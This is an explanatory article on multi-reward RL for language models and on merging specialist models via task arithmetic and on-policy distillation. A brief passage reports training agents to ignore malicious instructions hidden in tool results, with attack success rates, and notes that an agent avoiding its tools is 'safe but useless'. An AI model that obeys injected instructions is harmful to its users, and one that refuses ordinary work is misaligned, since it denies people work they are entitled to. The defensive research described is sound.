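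Both papers therefore subtract the average but don't divide by the standard deviation. In a test for *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications*, this made training faster and raised peak rewards. But when Liu and colleagues tried it on tool use, 0% of the trained model's answers used the required format correctly. This is probably because the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so without the division, prompts where the answers differed only in format had little influence on training.

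The distortion depends on the type of reward. Olaleye and colleagues point out that with yes-or-no rewards and four answers per prompt, the standard deviation is always 0.50 or 0.58 unless all the answers get the same reward. The weights therefore hardly change, but they can change a lot with more answers per prompt. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) argues that under this kind of normalisation, a reward of any size becomes dangerous if it keeps varying between answers while that variation dominates the advantages.

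### Rewards that are almost fully earned

In this made-up example, a model writes 16 answers to a problem. Half are correct, and all but one are short enough. The only over-long answer is correct. The last column uses a method that Wang, Chen and colleagues published in August 2026:

| Answer | Plain total | GDPO | GDPO with saturation weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
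| Correct but too long | 1 | **−2.78** | **0.11** |
| Wrong but short | 1 | −0.72 | −0.54 |

The last two columns show the sums before the final rescaling. GDPO discourages the long correct answer far more than the short wrong ones. Nearly every answer earns the length reward, so that reward's standard deviation is small and the one answer that misses it gets a very large penalty.

The method, SA-MRPO, reduces the weight of rewards that the model already earns most of the time:

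new weight = chosen weight × (1 − s)^k

Here, s is the average reward in the current batch as a share of the possible range, and k sets the strength of the effect. In the table, k is 0.75 and the batch averages are the same as this problem's. The length reward has an s of 15/16, so its weight falls to 0.125, while the correctness reward has an s of 1/2 and a weight of 0.59. If the model starts writing longer answers again, the weight on length rises.

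In mathematics, SA-MRPO was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, each based on a single training run. Its answers exceeded the length limit more often in ten of them, though never more than 1.7% of the time. In a test where the model learned to adjust the length of its reasoning, average accuracy rose from 22.8% to 26.6%, and the average answer grew from 333 to 459 tokens. In coding, SA-MRPO's programs passed more tests on three of four problem sets, but more of them failed to run on three of the four.

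*SAW* (2026) addresses the same problem by weighting each reward according to how much it still varies at each stage of training. When Wang, Chen and colleagues compared the methods, SA-MRPO averaged 49.9% and SAW 47.4%, and their answers were almost the same length. They trained each version only two or three times, and results varied by about two points between runs, so the difference may be due to chance.

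Saturation weights don't guarantee that the model keeps what it has learned. They can also put too much weight on a reward that can't improve further. If a faulty checker rejects a third of good answers, that reward never gets close to its maximum, so the method keeps its weight high as if it could still improve.

### Rewards that overlap

Rewarding one quality only when another is present makes the two rewards rise and fall together. To train a model to use tools, Olaleye and colleagues gave rewards for format, length and structure only if the accuracy score was positive. Adding such rewards counts what they have in common more than once. The researchers estimated that with four rewards, this overlap accounted for 57% of the variance in the total.

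Their method, WAS-PO, removes the correlations between the rewards before applying the weights. But this can turn a weight negative, so that the model learns to do the opposite of what the reward asks. For two rewards with weights a and b, where a is larger, the smaller weight becomes negative when their correlation is above

2ab / (a² + b²)

With weights of 1 and 0.3, the second reward's effective weight becomes negative when the correlation between the two rewards is above 0.55. In one mathematics experiment, the rewards for correctness and format had a correlation of about 0.98. The effective weights became 2.94 for correctness and −2.01 for format, and the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training.

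In tool use with three or four rewards, models trained with WAS-PO earned almost 4% more reward during training than those trained with GDPO. But they were no more accurate on new problems, and with four rewards they were slightly less accurate. Olaleye and colleagues also point out that overlap doesn't need correcting if the developer meant the weights to apply to the original rewards.

CorrGRPO, which Hu and colleagues published in September 2026, keeps the weighted sum and changes only the divisor. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the sum, which depends on how much each reward varies and how the rewards vary together, so a reward with a large scale can dominate it. In an example with three rewards, the largest accounts for 91% of the total variance. CorrGRPO instead calculates the divisor from the correlations between rewards, which don't depend on the rewards' scales.

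CorrGRPO ranks the answers within each group the same way GRPO does and changes only how much the group counts in training. It therefore avoids reversing a reward, but a reward with a large scale can still outweigh the others in the sum.

In coding, CorrGRPO had the highest average score at all four model sizes that Hu and colleagues tested. After CorrGRPO training, 51.5% of the largest model's programs passed every test, compared with 48.9% after GDPO and 47.3% after GRPO.

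They also trained agents to complete users' tasks while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the data returned by their tools. These goals can conflict, because an agent that avoids using its tools is safe but useless. On a benchmark they hadn't used for training, one model completed 64.8% of ordinary tasks before training, 30.0% after training with GRPO and 59.8% after training with CorrGRPO. On a different benchmark, attacks against the same model succeeded 13.5% of the time after GRPO and 6.2% after CorrGRPO.

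All these methods give every token in an answer the same advantage, even if a reward concerns only a few of them. A mistake in a function's name therefore lowers the advantage of every token in the answer. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, avoid this by having the model process its own answer with and without the information that each checker uses. The tokens whose predicted probabilities change most receive more of that reward's advantage. The researchers report that models trained this way learned faster and performed better than those trained with the comparison methods on database queries, tool use and instructions with several requirements.

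## Can separately trained language models be merged instead of their rewards?

Many developers now train a specialist model on each domain's own reward and then combine the specialists into a single model, instead of adding up the rewards. This suits tasks whose parts, such as mathematics and programming, have separate inputs.

*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the practical advantages of training a separate specialist model for each subject. Training in mathematics needs a program that checks answers, while training in software engineering needs a safe place to run code. Each team can choose its own reward and settings, and a failed training run sets back only that team. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists five recent models whose developers combine specialists through multi-teacher on-policy distillation: MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2. *KAT-Coder-V2.5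 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same approach for a coding model. An older method, which takes much less compute, merges the specialists' parameters directly.

### Merging the parameters

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) defines a task vector as a specialist's parameters minus those of the model it started from. To merge several specialists, a developer adds their task vectors to the starting model:

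new parameters = starting parameters + λ × (task vector 1 + task vector 2 + …)

In this made-up example, one parameter is 0.50 in the starting model, 0.58 in the mathematics specialist and 0.47 in the coding specialist, so its entries in the two task vectors are 0.08 and −0.03. The merged value is 0.55 if λ is 1, and 0.525, the average of the two specialists, if λ is 1/2. Subtracting a task vector instead of adding it makes the model worse at that task.

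*Rewarded soups* (2023) uses merging to trade off several rewards. The developer trains one copy of a model on each reward and then takes a weighted average of the copies' parameters. The developer can change the weights in this average without retraining, whereas training on a weighted sum of rewards requires a new run for each set of weights. Someone still has to choose the weights, but they can first look at how the merged models behave.

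Averaging parameters can give a working model when the specialists were trained from copies of one model, because their parts mostly stay in the same places. Two networks trained from different random starting points can do the same job with their parts in different places, so an average would mix unrelated numbers. If training moves the parameters only a little, the model's outputs change roughly in proportion, and the changes from two specialists roughly add up. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) uses this kind of linearity to explain task arithmetic. It concludes that the internal features of a model with two task vectors are close to the sum of the features of two models with one vector each.

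The coding changes must also not alter the model's mathematics answers. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call this property weight disentanglement and identify it as the crucial factor in combining such changes in models that handle images and text. They strengthened it by training a simplified version of the model, whose outputs change in exact proportion to changes in its parameters.

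### Learning from one specialist per prompt

In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the specialists teach a student model. Ma and colleagues first train a general model on examples. The student and all the specialists start as copies of it. After the specialists have trained on their own rewards, the student repeats these steps:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The specialist for that prompt's domain reads the answer and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point.
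3. Each token gets a score, log(specialist's probability / student's probability).
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 20%. The score is 0.69 if the specialist gives it 40%, and −1.39 if the specialist gives it 5%. Over many answers, updates based on these scores reduce the KL divergence between the student's predictions and the specialist's.

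"On-policy" means the student learns from its own answers. A student that only copies the specialists' answers gets no practice at continuing after its own mistakes. The student also gets a score for every token, which provides much more information than a single reward for the whole answer.

This stage doesn't need to convert between the units of the original rewards, because each reward has already been used to train its own specialist, and the specialists' scores are all logarithms of probability ratios.

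Ma and colleagues found that the student caught up with its instruction-following specialist after writing about 25,000 answers in that domain. A model trained by reinforcement learning on all the domains at once needed 150,000 to 180,000 answers in each. But the specialists had already trained on at least 150,000 answers each, so the reduction applies only to the last stage.

A stronger teacher can produce a worse student. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with a much larger model that was better at mathematics but had a different origin. The student's score on AIME 2026 dropped from 65.3% to 51.6%, below the 54.5% it had scored before distillation. With a variant that compared 64 likely tokens at each position, the score fell below 1%. The larger model's predictions were already further from the student's, so the student's answers received mostly negative scores. Zhang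 (2026) points out in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* that a negative score on a single token discourages the student from writing that token but doesn't show it what to write instead.

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a possible remedy called Δ-MOPD, in which the student copies how each teacher's predictions changed during the teacher's training, not the predictions themselves. This resembles task arithmetic applied to a model's outputs.

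### DeepSeek-V4 and MiMo-V2-Flash

The Chinese company DeepSeek used more than ten specialists for its V4 models, in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the quantity that training tries to reduce:

w₁ × KL(student, specialist 1) + w₂ × KL(student, specialist 2) + …

The weights usually reflect how important each specialist is, so DeepSeek still has to choose them. DeepSeek compares the student's and specialist's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, which has more than 100,000 entries. Scoring only the token the student wrote takes less computation, but DeepSeek says this often makes training unstable. It also says distillation largely avoids the loss of performance that is common when developers merge parameters or train on mixed rewards.

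Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters, has three kinds of teacher: specialists trained by reinforcement learning, models trained on examples, and the student's own earlier version. These are some of the results in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026):

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 89.3 | 93.9 | **94.1** |
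| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 77.5 | 82.6 | **83.2** |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Verified) | 67.8 | **74.2** | 73.4 |
| Web search (BrowseComp) | 42.5 | **51.7** | 45.4 |
| Creative writing (Arena-Hard) | **90.1** | **90.1** | 86.2 |

The last two rows contradict the report's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's peak performance in every domain. In web search, the student gained less than a third of its teacher's advantage. In creative writing, the strongest teacher was the student's own earlier version, and the student still got worse, perhaps because learning from the other teachers changed how it wrote.

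By default, Xiaomi also adds a reward for the whole answer. Each token's score becomes

log(specialist's probability / student's probability) + α × advantage

where the advantage comes from the answer's reward, as in GRPO. This brings back a weighted sum, and someone has to choose α.

### How longer answers get more weight

Distillation also weights the tasks, though less visibly. Suppose a batch contains a 9,800-token mathematics answer and a 200-token instruction-following answer. If the developer averages the scores over all 10,000 tokens, the instruction-following answer gets only 2% of the weight.

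Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MOPD*, measured this in a model with 3 billion parameters. Instruction following accounted for 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens used for training. The student improved least in that domain, relative to what it could have gained. The table compares their results with those of Ma and colleagues, who used a larger model and other specialists. It shows how much of the specialists' average gain each method recovered, where 0% is the student before merging or distillation and 100% matches the specialists:

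| Method | Ma and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging the parameters | 33% | 33% |
| Task arithmetic | 86% | 72% |
| Reinforcement learning on all domains together | 88% | 49% |
| Plain distillation from all the specialists | **94%** | 36% |
| Distillation with Gao and colleagues' corrections | – | **83%** |

The plain distillation results probably differ in part because Ma and colleagues first average the scores within each answer, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. Gao and colleagues also distilled each specialist into a separate student, which recovered 88% of the gain. The specialists were therefore good enough teachers, and most of the loss came from using all of them to teach one student.

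Giving every domain the same number of tokens fixes only part of the problem. The scores shrink as the student approaches a specialist, and they shrink faster in some domains than in others. Gao and colleagues therefore also shift weight toward the domains where the student is furthest behind. Their third correction recalculates the student's probabilities before each update, because the student changes while learning from the same batch of answers.

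Even with equal averaging, the mix of prompts weights the domains. Ma and colleagues drew 35% of their prompts from mathematics, 35% from instruction following and 30% from software engineering. These proportions don't depend on reward units, but they determine how much the student is trained on each domain.

### Specialists that have drifted apart

Merging is harder when the specialists have moved far from their common starting point. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, tested this with six specialists at the Chinese company Kuaishou. Each had trained on a large set of examples and then by reinforcement learning. Their domains included general reasoning, understanding images and carrying out business tasks with software tools. The paper appeared in November 2026 and compares these methods:

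| Method | Share of the specialists' average gain recovered |
|---|---|
| Averaging the parameters | 24.1% |
| Plain distillation | 30.0% |
| Task arithmetic | 37.1% |
| TIES, the best method of merging parameters | 42.3% |
| Open-MOPD | 69.2% |
| IM-MOPD, the best earlier method | 79.8% |
| Liang and colleagues' recipe | **97.0%** |

TIES keeps only the largest entries of each task vector and settles cases where one specialist raised a parameter and another lowered it. IM-MOPD combines merging with distillation.

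One of the recipe's four changes to plain distillation is to start the student from the average of its own parameters and those of all six specialists. Averaging makes a poor final model, but it brings the student's predictions closer to the specialists', which makes the specialists' scores more useful. Without this step, recovery was 19.9 percentage points lower.

The second change is to train mainly on prompts that a specialist answers better than the original student. Training on random prompts instead brought the student's predictions closer to the specialists' but lowered recovery by 13.9 points, probably because the models already agreed on most of those prompts. The student also gets another try at prompts it fails during training.

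Third, each specialist has equal weight, regardless of how long the answers in its domain are. Averaging over all tokens instead lowered performance by 30.6 points. Business tasks with tools then had the most influence, but the student became worse at them than before distillation.

Finally, a frozen copy of the averaged model acts as an extra teacher on prompts that the original student could already answer. This keeps the student from drifting too far while it learns from the specialists. Removing this teacher lowered performance by 30.5 points.

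These steps recovered 91.3% of the gain. The student was still lagging in general reasoning, so a second stage averaged it with the specialist in that domain and trained the resulting model for ten more updates. General reasoning rose from 96.9% to 99.6% of the specialist's score, while two other domains fell by about one point.

The percentages make the differences look bigger than they are, because the whole gain was 3.57 points: the specialists averaged 73.67 on the tests and the original student 70.10. The recipe beat IM-MOPD by 0.62 points. Many of the tests were also internal to the company. In a second experiment with public data and five other specialists, the recipe recovered 97.5% and IM-MOPD 94.1%.

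In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (November 2026), Chang, Wu and colleagues suggest that a simpler recipe can be enough. They merged five specialists that work with images and text, weighting each equally. Merging alone closed 74% of the gap between the original model and the best specialist in each domain, and 50 updates of distillation raised that to 92%. They averaged over all tokens. Adding the corrections from Gao and colleagues' method to a plain version of it lowered the average score from 69.0 to 68.5.

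Both papers start distillation from a merged model, so that choice can't explain why averaging over tokens did much more harm in one than in the other. A possible explanation is that Chang and colleagues' merged model was already much closer to its specialists, which left less for distillation to do. Two of their five specialists had also trained on several domains before specialising, but starting from a merged model still worked well with a second set of four narrower specialists.

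### Reinforcement learning or examples for the teachers

How a specialist model is trained also affects how well it teaches another model. In *TRAIN4MERGE* (September 2026), Huang, Huang and colleagues trained two specialists for each of three domains: operating a phone, solving geometry problems and finding items on a screen. One learned by reinforcement learning and the other from examples. They picked versions with similar scores and used each to teach a new student model.

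The phone specialist trained by reinforcement learning succeeded on 23.4% of attempts, and the other phone specialist on 22.8%. The first specialist's student succeeded on 24.2% of attempts (85 of 351), and the second's on 19.9% (70 of 351). In the other two domains, the student of the reinforcement-learning specialist led by less than one point.

When all three specialists taught one student, recovery was 138% for specialists trained by reinforcement learning and 85% for those trained on examples. Part of this difference comes from how recovery is measured, because the reinforcement-learning specialists had gained less themselves. The students' average scores were 60.0 and 59.0 respectively, and the student of the example-trained specialists was better at geometry. Huang and colleagues chose each student's best version using the same tests they report, so both groups' scores are somewhat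 too high.

They suggest that reinforcement learning makes better teachers because it changes the model less. Specialists trained by reinforcement learning had moved only 20% to 37% as far from the starting parameters as those trained on examples. A third phone specialist, trained first on examples and then by reinforcement learning, fell between the other two in both distance and its student's score. This fits their explanation, but they didn't vary the distance while keeping the training method the same. Their explanation also fits MiMo-V2-Flash, where the student learned little from the web-search teacher, the only one of the best teachers that was trained on examples.

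### Skills that the student must use together

A student can do well in every specialist's domain and still struggle with tasks that need two skills at once. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, tested this in November 2026 with a student of 8 billion parameters. It learned pairs of skills from stronger outside models, on separate prompts for each skill:

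| Combined task | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing software, which needs coding and tool use (SWE-bench Verified) | 6.6 | **8.1** |
| Mathematics in long documents (DocMath) | 55.4 | **60.6** |
| Mathematics in long texts (GSM-Infinite) | **50.9** | 49.8 |
| Questions about long pieces of code (LongBench-v2 Code) | 44.0 | 44.0 |

The student improved by 9% on average on the separate skills, but scored 18% to 24% below the best teacher on the combined tasks. On the questions about code, its teachers scored 50 and 58.

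Reinforcement learning on both skills together did slightly worse on these combined tasks. But in a small arithmetic experiment, where models practised two operations separately and then had to combine them, distilled students stopped improving at about 80% to 90%, and the model trained by reinforcement learning eventually overtook them. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer that none of the teachers would have given, while a distilled student learns only from its teachers' predictions.

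Wang and colleagues also found that students got worse at problems outside their training. After learning from specialists in easier mathematics, students kept 97% of their teachers' scores on easy tests but fell 8.6 points below the original model on harder ones. The specialists had fallen by 11.4 points, so distillation reduced the forgetting but didn't prevent it. A stronger teacher alone wasn't enough either, but with a stronger teacher and 10% of the prompts drawn from a broader set of problems, the student did better than the original model on all five tests.

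Another remedy is to mix in prompts from a different domain and use the original model as the teacher for them, much as Liang and colleagues' recipe uses a frozen copy. Adding coding prompts raised the student's score on AIME 2025 from 60.8% to 67.5% and lowered its score on an easy mathematics test by only 0.18 points.

### Two specialists for the same answer

Most systems use one specialist per prompt. In *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, each prompt goes to one of twelve specialists. *MOPD-Router* notes that most developers choose the specialist by the prompt's domain label. This avoids conflicts between specialists, but it doesn't determine what should happen when two sub-tasks matter for the same answer. If someone asks for code to break into a website, the prompt could go to the coding specialist, and a safety specialist would have no influence on the answer.

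DeepSeek's formula could in principle apply two specialists to the same token. If their weights add up to 1, the best compromise at that token is

student's probability ∝ (specialist 1's probability)^w₁ × (specialist 2's probability)^w₂

This averages the logarithms of the specialists' probabilities, much as Haarnoja and colleagues averaged Q-values for robots. Suppose the student is choosing between helping and refusing, and each specialist has a weight of 0.5. If the coding specialist would help 90% of the time and the safety specialist 10% of the time, the student helps half the time. If the coding specialist would help 99.9% of the time instead, the student helps 91% of the time.

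A specialist's confidence therefore has the same effect as a reward's scale. The coding specialist may be more confident only because it trained for longer, which is not a reason to give coding more weight relative to safety. *MOPD-Router* describes H-OPD, a method that chooses between two teachers at each token according to confidence. This suits teachers that share a goal but have different knowledge.

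A developer could also train a specialist on prompts that need both skills. Its reward would have to cover both, so the developer would again have to decide how to combine the two skills' rewards.
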